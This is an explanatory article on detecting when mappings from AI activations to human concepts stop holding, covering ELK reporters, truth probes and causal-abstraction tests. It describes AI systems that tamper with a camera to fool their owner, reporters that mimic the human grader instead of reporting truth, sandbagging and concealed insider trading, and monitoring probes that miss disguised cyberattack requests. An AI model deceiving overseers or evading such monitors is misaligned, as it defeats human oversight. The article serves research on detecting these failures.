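# Detecting when a mapping between human and AI concepts stops holding

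## What does it mean for a concept mapping to stop holding?

A concept mapping is a function from the internal states of an AI system to the values of a human concept. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, pass long lists of numbers called activations between layers, and none of those numbers has a label such as "diamond" or "true". Anyone who wants to ask a network about diamonds, or give it a goal that mentions them, needs a mapping that turns activations into answers. People can seldom write this mapping by hand, so they fit it to examples whose answers they know, test it on more examples of the same kind, and then use it on states that nobody has checked.

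In some of those states, the rule will give a wrong answer, or a confident answer to a question that no longer makes sense, and the output will look the same as when the rule worked. Researchers study how to specify exactly where a mapping holds, and how a person or program could detect that a state lies outside that range. The work comes partly from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and partly from the engineering of safety-critical software such as aircraft landing systems.

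### The diamond in the vault

The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory. An AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery. The core of the AI is a predictor, a learned model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage scores well.

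A search of this kind favours any plan that ends in good footage. A plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or that feeds the camera a false image, scores as well as one that keeps thieves out. To forecast the footage from a tampering plan, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, because the tampering produces the footage. The predictor therefore already contains the information the owner needs, and the ELK report is named after the problem of extracting it.

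The difficulty is that the predictor may describe the world very differently from the owner. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations an agent uses to describe the world, and two ontologies can both support excellent predictions while sharing hardly any terms. In the report's worked example, a person treats the diamond's location as one variable with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has a separate variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. To translate, one searches the points until one finds the diamond, then checks which of the person's values covers those coordinates.

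That mapping is easy to write down. Christiano and colleagues expect harder cases in practice, and they worry most about a mismatch so messy that neither ontology can be described as a finer or coarser version of the other. Nobody could then write the mapping by inspection, so it would have to be learned through training.

### Two mappings that agree until someone tampers with the camera

The ELK report calls this kind of learned mapping a reporter. A reporter is an extra output attached to the predictor that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The natural way to train one is to collect situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and to reward the reporter for agreeing with their labels. These situations could be episodes in which a weak AI runs the vault, since any tampering there is obvious.

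Two kinds of reporter can answer every question in such data correctly. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's variables and gives the answer they imply. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and outputs what a person who saw them would believe. The person's belief is correct on every training example, so the two reporters agree. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing old footage, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* makes the same point with two worlds that have identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone, so the human simulator must give the same answer in both.

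Better labels help only partly. ARC tests ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it fails. In one proposal, a human operator runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the data using inside knowledge. Training on these labels penalises a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. It doesn't penalise one that simulates a far more thorough observer, who checks every camera vulnerability a human could have thought of, but that reporter still fails once the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows. Another proposal penalises complicated reporters, on the ground that a dictionary between the AI's concepts and human ones should be simpler to specify than a whole simulated person. The breaker replies that the dictionary grows with the predictor while the person stays the same size, so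 for a large enough predictor the simulation is simpler.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this worry. It represents training as a graph of which variables affect which, with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and rewards. It also generalizes the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which reproduces the verdicts of whatever process grades the answers. If the grader never errs during training but would err in at least one situation outside it, any training method that does not distinguish among agents that perform optimally in training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. If the grader does err in training, and the errors follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator.

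In their example, an engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. An agent trained on those labels may learn to predict whether the code is correct, or it may learn to predict how the engineer would label it. These predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible but does not estimate how likely it is. It covers only methods that select agents by their behaviour, not methods that look inside the network. Still, it means that a perfect record in training cannot by itself show that a mapping will hold later, which is why we want a test that runs while the mapping is in use.

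### The region where a mapping holds

Write t(s) for the value that the mapping gives in state s, and c(s) for the value that the human concept has there. The validity region of the mapping is the set of states where c(s) exists and the two agree to a stated tolerance ε:

V = { s : |t(s) − c(s)| ≤ ε }

For a yes-or-no concept, the tolerance ε is zero and the condition becomes t(s) = c(s). For a measured quantity, ε depends on the use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik et al., 2026) studies a network that locates four reference points on a runway from an image taken during approach. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres, so two pixels would be a sensible ε.

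*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the same definition for image classifiers, using the term "scope" for the set of inputs on which a classifier's output equals the true answer. The scope therefore depends on the particular network as well as on the data, and retraining with different starting weights will probably change it. The direct translator and the human simulator are an extreme case, since they learn from the same examples but have very different validity regions.

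A validity check is any procedure that takes a state and returns whether to trust the mapping there. A perfect check flags every state outside V and no state inside it. Real checks sometimes miss a state where the mapping fails, or raise a false alarm on one where it works. Guérin and colleagues connect misses with a loss of safety and false alarms with a loss of availability, meaning that the system throws away good answers. When a check flags a state, the system can abstain by declining to give a value or by passing the case to a human. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes well-calibrated confidence as what allows a model to answer "I do not know" where it would otherwise answer wrongly.

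To build a check, people usually need a trusted set, a collection of examples where they know either the concept's value or that the output came about for the normal reason. For the vault, this would be a set of episodes in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from such a set and proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, a method that flags new outputs that arise inside the model for a different reason.

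Many checks also rely on a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations. Probes can work surprisingly well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites 2022 work by Burns and colleagues that found directions in activation space tracking whether a statement is true, without using any truth labels. A probe can be the concept mapping itself or, as in the runway study, a check on one. Valentin and colleagues broke the network's internal features into 512 recurring components and fitted a small classifier to the pattern of active ones, so that the system could discard a prediction when the network had detected too few runway features. The classifier needed only 34 of the 512 components and reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set. It tests for the presence of runway features, which a good prediction requires, but does not measure the pixel error itself.

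AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of a check that outputs a score. It is the probability that the check scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three states outside the validity region score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four states inside it score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all four inside scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than three, so the outside state scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs and the AUROC is 0.83. Someone still has to choose the threshold above which the check flags a state. At 0.5, the check misses one of the three outside states and falsely flags one of the four inside states. At 0.35, it catches all three outside states and still falsely flags one inside state.

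A check can also have a high AUROC and still be nearly useless as an alarm when failures are rare. If 100 of 100,000 states lie outside the validity region, a check that catches 90% of those and flags 5% of the rest raises 5,085 flags. Only 90 of them, fewer than one in fifty, are correct. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve as a companion measure for such settings, since it takes into account the share of flags that are correct.

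### Wrong translations, unsettled concepts and harmless novelty

When people say a mapping between human and AI concepts "breaks down" in a new situation, at least three different things could be happening.

A **wrong translation** occurs when the concept has a definite value and the mapping gives a different one. The diamond is either in the room or it is not, and the human simulator gets it wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider only failures of this kind, which they call the "narrow" version of the problem, so a counterexample counts only if the answer is unambiguously wrong. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for a change in the probability of a label given an input. By that definition, the thief's tampering is a concept shift for any mapping that uses only the footage, because the same picture of a diamond no longer makes the diamond's presence likely.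 This machine learning term is confusing here because the meaning of "the diamond is in the room" has not changed.

A concept is **unsettled** when the state gives it no definite value, so no translation could be right. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term model splintering for the process that leads to this, in which features that were valid in one model of the world break down in another. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, explains that most human concepts are bundles of correlated features, so splintering occurs when those correlations fail. Training data may never show that the features are separate. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a toy task in which each image shows one digit above another. A zero above a zero is labeled "zero", and a one above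 a one is labeled "one". These labels don't determine whether to classify an image of a zero above a one by its top digit or its bottom digit.

Temperature is a physical example from the same interview. The everyday notion of a hot day splits into two concepts, the physicist's temperature (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the sensation of heat. On the ground, the two mostly rise and fall together. In the thin upper atmosphere, the gas can pass 1,000 °C by the physicist's measure and still deliver almost no heat to anything it touches, so "is it hot up there?" has no answer until somebody says which concept they mean. Armstrong's moral example is human rights, which Armstrong argues have been fairly easy to extend because a clear line separates humans from other animals. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, with different minds and perhaps different values, that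 line would have been much harder to draw.

Armstrong calls the remedy concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to a new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. There may be one plausible extension or several, and the primer's main example, death, shows how a case can move between these categories. Before heart surgery, "the heart has stopped" was a good test for death because it coincided with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. A police AI that applied this test today would arrest transplant surgeons. When surgeons first restarted hearts, the concept of death was arguably unsettled. Now that most people accept brain death as the definition, the AI would clearly be mistranslating the concept.

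The formal literature mostly sets aside unsettled concepts. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, and they leave open what an honest answer would be when a variable corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. Christiano and colleagues offer a partial solution. If someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute, it may be unclear whether it is still the same chair, but "nothing has happened to it" is clearly false, and for safety the owner mainly needs to know that something happened. They add that once it becomes ambiguous whether people are alive or healthy, things have already gone wrong, so a system that keeps the world ordinary need not resolve the ambiguity. That seems right for guarding a diamond, but it is less reassuring for a concept like human rights, where a hard case can arise without anyone having done anything sinister.

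**Harmless novelty** is a state unlike anything in the training data for which the mapping still works. Armstrong's example is a car in a new colour, which is still obviously a car. An input unlike those drawn from the training distribution is called "out-of-distribution", or OOD, and even one that differs greatly can be harmless. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test photographs for a classifier that was right on 94% of the originals. Its accuracy fell to 80% at the first step up in brightness, 55% at the next and 38% at the strongest. An OOD detector that rejected all the images from the first step would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

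The closest standard term is pure feature drift, which *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) defines as a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. The match is not exact, because feature drift describes a change in the world, and a learned mapping can fail under it. For example, a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve becomes inaccurate further along, even though the curve hasn't changed. Novel inputs are therefore harmless only if the learned mapping also holds for them.

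### What a check ought to flag

The definition of the validity region mostly determines what a check should flag. The check should flag wrong translations and unsettled concepts, because in both cases the mapping fails to give the value that the concept has. It should ignore harmless novelty but flag mistakes on familiar inputs, which a test for unfamiliarity would miss. Alignment Research Center similarly observes that a model's internal workings may be abnormal on an innocuous input and normal on an outlier.

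In practice nobody can see directly which kind of state they are facing, and unfamiliarity is at least some evidence that the mapping has failed. How much evidence should trigger a flag depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it is better to flag whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1%, and a check that cautious will stop many states that turn out to be fine. That may be worthwhile for a vault with one irreplaceable diamond, but it could make the mapping useless for a system that handles millions of routine cases.

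Wrong translations and unsettled concepts also call for different responses once they are flagged. Someone can open the vault to check whether the diamond is there, but no inspection will show whether a Neanderthal has human rights, because people have not decided how the concept applies. Anyone asked for the answer is making that decision. Armstrong suggests that an AI could meanwhile act conservatively, favouring options that look acceptable under every plausible extension of the concept. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, objected that two extensions might be exact opposites in the new situation, so that no option would be acceptable under both. Armstrong accepted that the conservative approach does not work for strictly opposed values, but said he would ignore a sudden reversal unless something in people's earlier preferences or behaviour pointed to it.

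## How do learned mappings fail in new contexts?

Researchers have found many learned mappings that work on one set of inputs and fail on another. Often their accuracy drops towards chance. In stranger cases the mapping reverses, consistently scoring false statements as truer than true ones.

### Meanings that change with the dataset

Researchers can guess what a neuron represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 all asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

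Other neurons behaved the same way. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 neurons across four datasets and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions in activation space (arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons) showed patterns about as often as single neurons did. Their explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, where neighbouring sentences resemble each other, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction have something in common. They distinguish global concepts, whose direction means the same thing everywhere, from dataset-level concepts, whose direction has a meaning only in that dataset's region. In any one dataset, 23% to 30% of the neuron-and-word pairs they tested showed the word becoming steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, but only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four datasets.

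Explanations of how a network computes something can fail in the same way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to match nested brackets, then compressed the numbers that determine which earlier bracket one layer attends to. Four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the network's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the network stayed almost perfect but the compressed copy diverged from it considerably, so anyone relying on the copy would have underestimated the network. Another simplification would have led them to overestimate it, because it slightly outperformed the network on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

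### A truth probe that reverses during a conversation

A single conversation can change the context enough to cause this kind of failure. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. They then trained a logistic regression probe to score correct answers high and incorrect ones low, using a weighted sum of the activations. They trained it on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and held back 10% of these for testing.

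They summarise the probe's performance with a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [ φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻) ]

Here φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the correct answer and a⁻ is the incorrect one. If "No" scores 2 on the sound question and "Yes" scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it adds −3. A margin near zero means the probe no longer separates the answers, and a clearly negative one means it separates them the wrong way round.

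In Lampinen and colleagues' first test, a short exchange, the user declares that today is "opposite day" and the model then gives two wrong answers, including that the Earth is larger than the Sun. By the end of the exchange, the margin on the held-out science questions was negative. A similar probe for ethical answers also flipped. They suspected that the probe had learned something like "the answer the model is supposed to give", which normally matches the truth because developers train models to answer correctly. They refitted it on a mixture of ordinary questions and the same questions asked on opposite day. To do well on both, a probe has to score the true answer higher even when the model is supposed to give the false one.

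The refitted probe still reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed two existing scripts as though Gemma had taken part in them: a published conversation about whether the model is conscious, and a role-play in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both cases, the margin stayed roughly the same on generic questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The same thing happened when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself.

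The consciousness result is open to dispute, since people disagree about the correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), and the concept may be unsettled there. The chakra questions have clearer answers. Gemma's own answers changed too, as these accuracy figures from Lampinen and colleagues show:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
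|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Suppose an operator checks the probe during the chakra conversation by asking 20 general questions with known answers. The model would get about 19 right, compared with nearly 20 without the earlier conversation, and the probe's margin on them would look adequate. The operator would conclude that the mapping still held, even though the model was getting every chakra question wrong and the probe was scoring the wrong answers higher. Whether a state lies in the validity region depends on both the question and the context, so a spot check has to include questions on the conversation's topic, but the operator often doesn't know the answers to those. An anomaly score on the activations might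 flag the whole conversation as unusual, even though the results on the general questions show that much of the mapping would still hold.

The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so it may not go away as models grow. It also matters for controlling a model, because adding a direction that normally pushed Gemma towards "yes" pushed it towards "no" after the chakra conversation, although it worked as intended after the consciousness one. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a handful of conversations and did not establish the mechanism behind the change.

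### From one task to another

Truth probes also fail to transfer between more ordinary tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. They compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5. The exception was a pair of general-knowledge datasets, which scored above 0.7 and transferred well to each other. "Orthogonal" slightly overstates this, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Still, probes trained on six of the tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task, and the best linear combination of the six separate probes also did worse.

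Azizian and colleagues also tried to keep a probe from labelling more than 30% of incorrect answers as correct on an unseen task. With its default threshold, the probe mislabelled 34% of them on average, and at least 69% on the worst fifth of tests. A cautious calibration method lowered the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers that the probe correctly labelled from 52% to 24%.

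*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful account. The study used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, but these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the user asks it to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction. A probe trained on the second kind had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths, which means it usually ranked true statements below false ones. Yet a single probe trained on all the types of truth and both kinds of lying did well on all of them, so a general truth direction does exist.

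The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven tasks, it came close to matching the specialised probes. In both studies, a shared direction worked when the training data included the domain in question. This is little help in judging whether a mapping holds in a new context, because a new context has no training examples.

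Ying and colleagues can predict how well a probe will transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity). Their measure is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / ( √(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb) )

where a and b are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the new domain. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data, so the close fit is not very surprising: a probe that ranks examples much as an accurate probe does will be accurate too. To calculate it, one also needs probe b, which someone has already trained on labelled examples from the new domain. Anyone with those labels could measure the first probe's accuracy directly.

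Adding the word "not" to a statement can reverse a probe's output. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones. This would happen if the probes detected whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement. The choice of layer therefore greatly changed the validity region but barely affected accuracy on the training task.

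### Why some probes generalise better

Google DeepMind ran into these problems when it built probes for a product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest probe scored every token (a word or part of one) and averaged the scores. It missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% of attacks hidden among large amounts of computer code. A hundred suspicious tokens among 900,000 harmless ones barely change an average. The probe may have scored the suspicious tokens as well as before and failed because it averaged the scores.

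The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Although they trained it only on short prompts, it missed 3.03% of long attacks and falsely flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. Another design, which picks out the highest-scoring individual tokens, missed 0.4% but falsely flagged 7.76%. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources. The selected probe handled long prompts well but still missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data.

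Varied data may help because it stops a probe from relying on quirks of one dataset. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. They then split the training activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and looked for small sets of components that transferred. When they used labelled examples from the new tasks to guide the search, a probe restricted to about 15 components reached 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging. Most of these components were not among those the original probe weighted most heavily. Without those labels, they asked a language model to judge which components looked general,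 and a probe restricted to its choices reached 0.881 and 0.662. The training activations therefore already contained a signal that transferred, but ordinary training favoured features specific to the role-play data.

Training on varied data only partly solves the problem. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes for intent on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, repeating this for each dataset in turn. The best design averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on the held-out datasets, down from 0.998 on familiar data. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how correlation between concepts affects probes. They used artificial sentences and controlled how often concepts occurred together, such as positive sentiment and a scientific subject. Probes identified the concepts consistently up to a correlation of 0.5 and did worse above that. If two concepts coincide in every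 example, as in Armstrong's stacked digits, no method can separate them without further assumptions.

### Did the probe ever track truth?

A probe may reverse in a new context because it found the model's encoding of truth in the original context, but the model encodes truth differently in the new one. People may then have to refit the probe for each new context. Alternatively, the probe may have learned only a correlate of truth, such as "what a helpful assistant would say". In that case, better training data could produce a probe that works in both contexts.

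Some of the evidence from Lampinen and colleagues suggests that the probe tracks a correlate of the concept. In one experiment, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's scores flipped depending on which side was speaking. Plainly fictional stories affected the scores much less than conversations did. The researchers attribute the changes to role-playing rather than to a change in what the model knows. Refitting the probe on opposite day rules out one correlate but leaves others, such as "what the current character holds to be true".

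The most direct test is to collect examples where truth and the suspected correlate disagree. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed true and false answers under the same character's instructions, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the instructions. Many of the eight existing probes failed. They also built datasets where truth conflicts with how likely the words are, what the character believes, or whether the answer follows instructions. In one example, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Every existing probe failed at least one of these three tests. A new probe, whose training data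 included true answers that broke instructions, passed all three and performed best overall.

In that setting, a probe could still read truth, and the older probes had been relying partly on things other than truth. It is less clear whether this also explains the chakra result, because von Klinski and colleagues set up each character with a single instruction instead of a long conversation. Running their probe on the chakra conversation would help. If it still scored the correct answers higher, the earlier probe had learned a correlate of truth. If its scores reversed too, a change in encoding would become more plausible, though an unnoticed correlate could still be responsible.

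There is also evidence that encodings move. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compared the truth direction in Llama 3.1 8B when the model was told to be honest and when it was told to lie. The two directions were almost parallel in the layers where true and false statements first separated, then rotated apart until they were nearly opposite in the later layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to fit the instruction. If so, a probe at an earlier layer could track the fact, while one at a later layer tracked the answer the model was about to give. Choosing an earlier layer would not have helped in the chakra conversation, where the probe reversed at every layer from which Lampinen and colleagues could read factuality reliably.

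Retraining a probe in the new context does not show whether the encoding moved or the old probe had learned a correlate. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for correct answers transferred poorly between datasets, while probes trained on each dataset separately still worked. The information had therefore survived, but that is expected under either explanation. A probe's score can also fall because the new data contains less information about the target. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), one probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on unfamiliar data, and that drop alone could not show whether this was the cause or the network's representation had got worse.

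Behaviour provides further evidence, because a model whose encoding of truth has changed should defend its new claims and reason from them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B further training to play historical figures. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, scores for the figures' outdated beliefs rose by only 0.05. The model defended these beliefs 14% of the time when challenged and reasoned from them 35% of the time. Effects were larger for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. Scores for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and across all topics the model defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. But truth scores and behaviour don't always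 change together. A more intensive form of character training raised the scores by only 0.12, yet the model defended its claims 62% of the time.

Lampinen and colleagues tried something similar on the chakra conversation, adding a turn in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. The probe's margin on chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct answers but did not become positive. One might have expected a fuller recovery if the model had merely been playing a role it could drop.

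## How can the region where a mapping holds be measured?

A successful probe shows that a network's activations carry information about a concept, but the network may not use that information. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations that supposedly encode the concept and checking whether the output changes as it should. Repeating the test on many pairs of inputs shows where a proposed mapping holds.

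### Swapping a value between two runs

These tests come from the theory of causal abstraction, which compares a detailed causal model with a simpler one. The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a nutrition study that replaces the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish (C, F and P) with one variable, calories (4C + 9F + 4P). A dish with 50 g of carbohydrate, 10 g of fat and 20 g of protein has 370 calories, and so does one with 20 g, 20 g and 27.5 g. The simpler model treats the two dishes as the same, so it is accurate only if they have the same effect on a customer's weight.

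For a neural network, the detailed model is the network itself and the simpler one is an algorithm it might be following. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y at some location L and then adds z. They test this with an interchange intervention:

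1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L.
3. Run it on the base input again, replacing the activations at L with the recorded ones.
4. Work out what the algorithm gives after the same swap. S becomes 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the base input's z gives 12.

The network passes if it outputs 12. If L encoded only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network made no use of L, the output would still be 6. In symbols, base input b and source input s pass when

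N(b; L ← L(s)) = A(b; S ← S(s))

where N is the network's output, A is the algorithm's output, and the arrow means "set to the value it has on s". Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of tested pairs that pass:

IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) that satisfy the equation) / (number of pairs tested)

If every possible pair passes, L encodes x + y and the network uses L the way the algorithm uses S. The pairing of L with S, called an alignment, is then a concept mapping from activations to a quantity people understand.

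Real networks seldom give a concept its own neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for a set of directions in activation space and swaps only the part of the activations that lies along them:

h_new = h_b + QᵀQ(h_s − h_b)

Here h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and source inputs, and the rows of Q are the directions. Training adjusts Q until swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts, while the network's weights stay fixed. Restricting the alignment to straight directions matters because a flexible enough alignment could do part of the computation itself. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites a warning from Sutter and colleagues that a successful test is weaker evidence under some alignments.

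Swaps are much more selective than probes. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then looked for the place where it compares the objects of the two sentences. Probes found this information at nearly every location tested, while swaps succeeded at only a few. But a swap can only install activations that some real input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) therefore classifies interchange abstraction as a weaker relation than full causal abstraction, which must hold for arbitrary internal states.

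### What an average conceals

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that when an alignment has an IIA of 70%, the algorithm might be a mostly correct description of the network or a completely misleading one. If the failures are scattered at random, so that any swap has a 30% chance of going wrong, there is no group of inputs on which anyone can rely on the mapping. But the mapping might instead work perfectly within 84% of the inputs and fail whenever either member of a pair comes from outside that group. It would then have a large validity region, and the IIA would still be about 70%, because 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.7.

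An IIA score also depends on which tests the researcher chose. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes such scores as averages over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If the algorithm has several variables, swapping each with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping each with probability 0.5, and a high score on the first says little about the second. For n tests fixed in advance, the measured average lies within

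√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Pinning the score down to within one percentage point at 95% confidence therefore takes about 18,400 swaps by this formula. Asiaee also gives methods that remain valid when researchers check the results as they arrive or concentrate on suspected failures, and some of these need far fewer swaps. All of these bounds apply to the average over the chosen distribution. They don't locate the failures or cover inputs from anywhere else.

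### From a score to a region

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tried to locate the failures. They treated each input as a point in a graph and connected two inputs if the swap succeeded in both directions. They then looked for the largest clique, a set of inputs that are all connected to one another. Within a clique, the algorithm describes the network without exception.

They did this for 1,000 sentence pairs the network had classified correctly, which took a million swaps for each location and variable they tested. They also required every clique to contain at least two inputs whose swap should change the answer, because swaps that should leave the answer the same are easy to pass. For almost every variable, BERT had a clique that covered a substantial share of the examples. The cliques were much smaller in a weaker network, which got 46% of the test questions right, compared with BERT's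 88%. Clique size clearly distinguishes the two explanations of a 70% score. If 30% of swaps failed at random, swaps in both directions would succeed for 49% of pairs of inputs, and the largest clique among 1,000 inputs would have only about 15 members.

A clique is a strict standard because a single failed swap keeps an input out. Pîslar and colleagues relaxed it by choosing a minimum IIA, which they call faithfulness, and adding inputs to a group as long as the group's average stayed above that level. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, after training it to add three numbers between 1 and 10, a task with 1,000 possible inputs.

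Swaps showed that the model represented the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and only their complete sum by layer 11. Between those layers, several hypotheses were partly right. The best was that the model had added x and y but not yet z, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so z cannot affect how it processes y. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the model represents different quantities for different inputs in these middle layers, so they divided the inputs among several algorithms. They assigned any input that fitted none of them to a "trivial" algorithm, which goes from the numbers to their sum without specifying any steps in between. They define the strength of an explanation as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial algorithm. At layer 7, combinations of algorithms explained more inputs than any single one when the required faithfulness was high.

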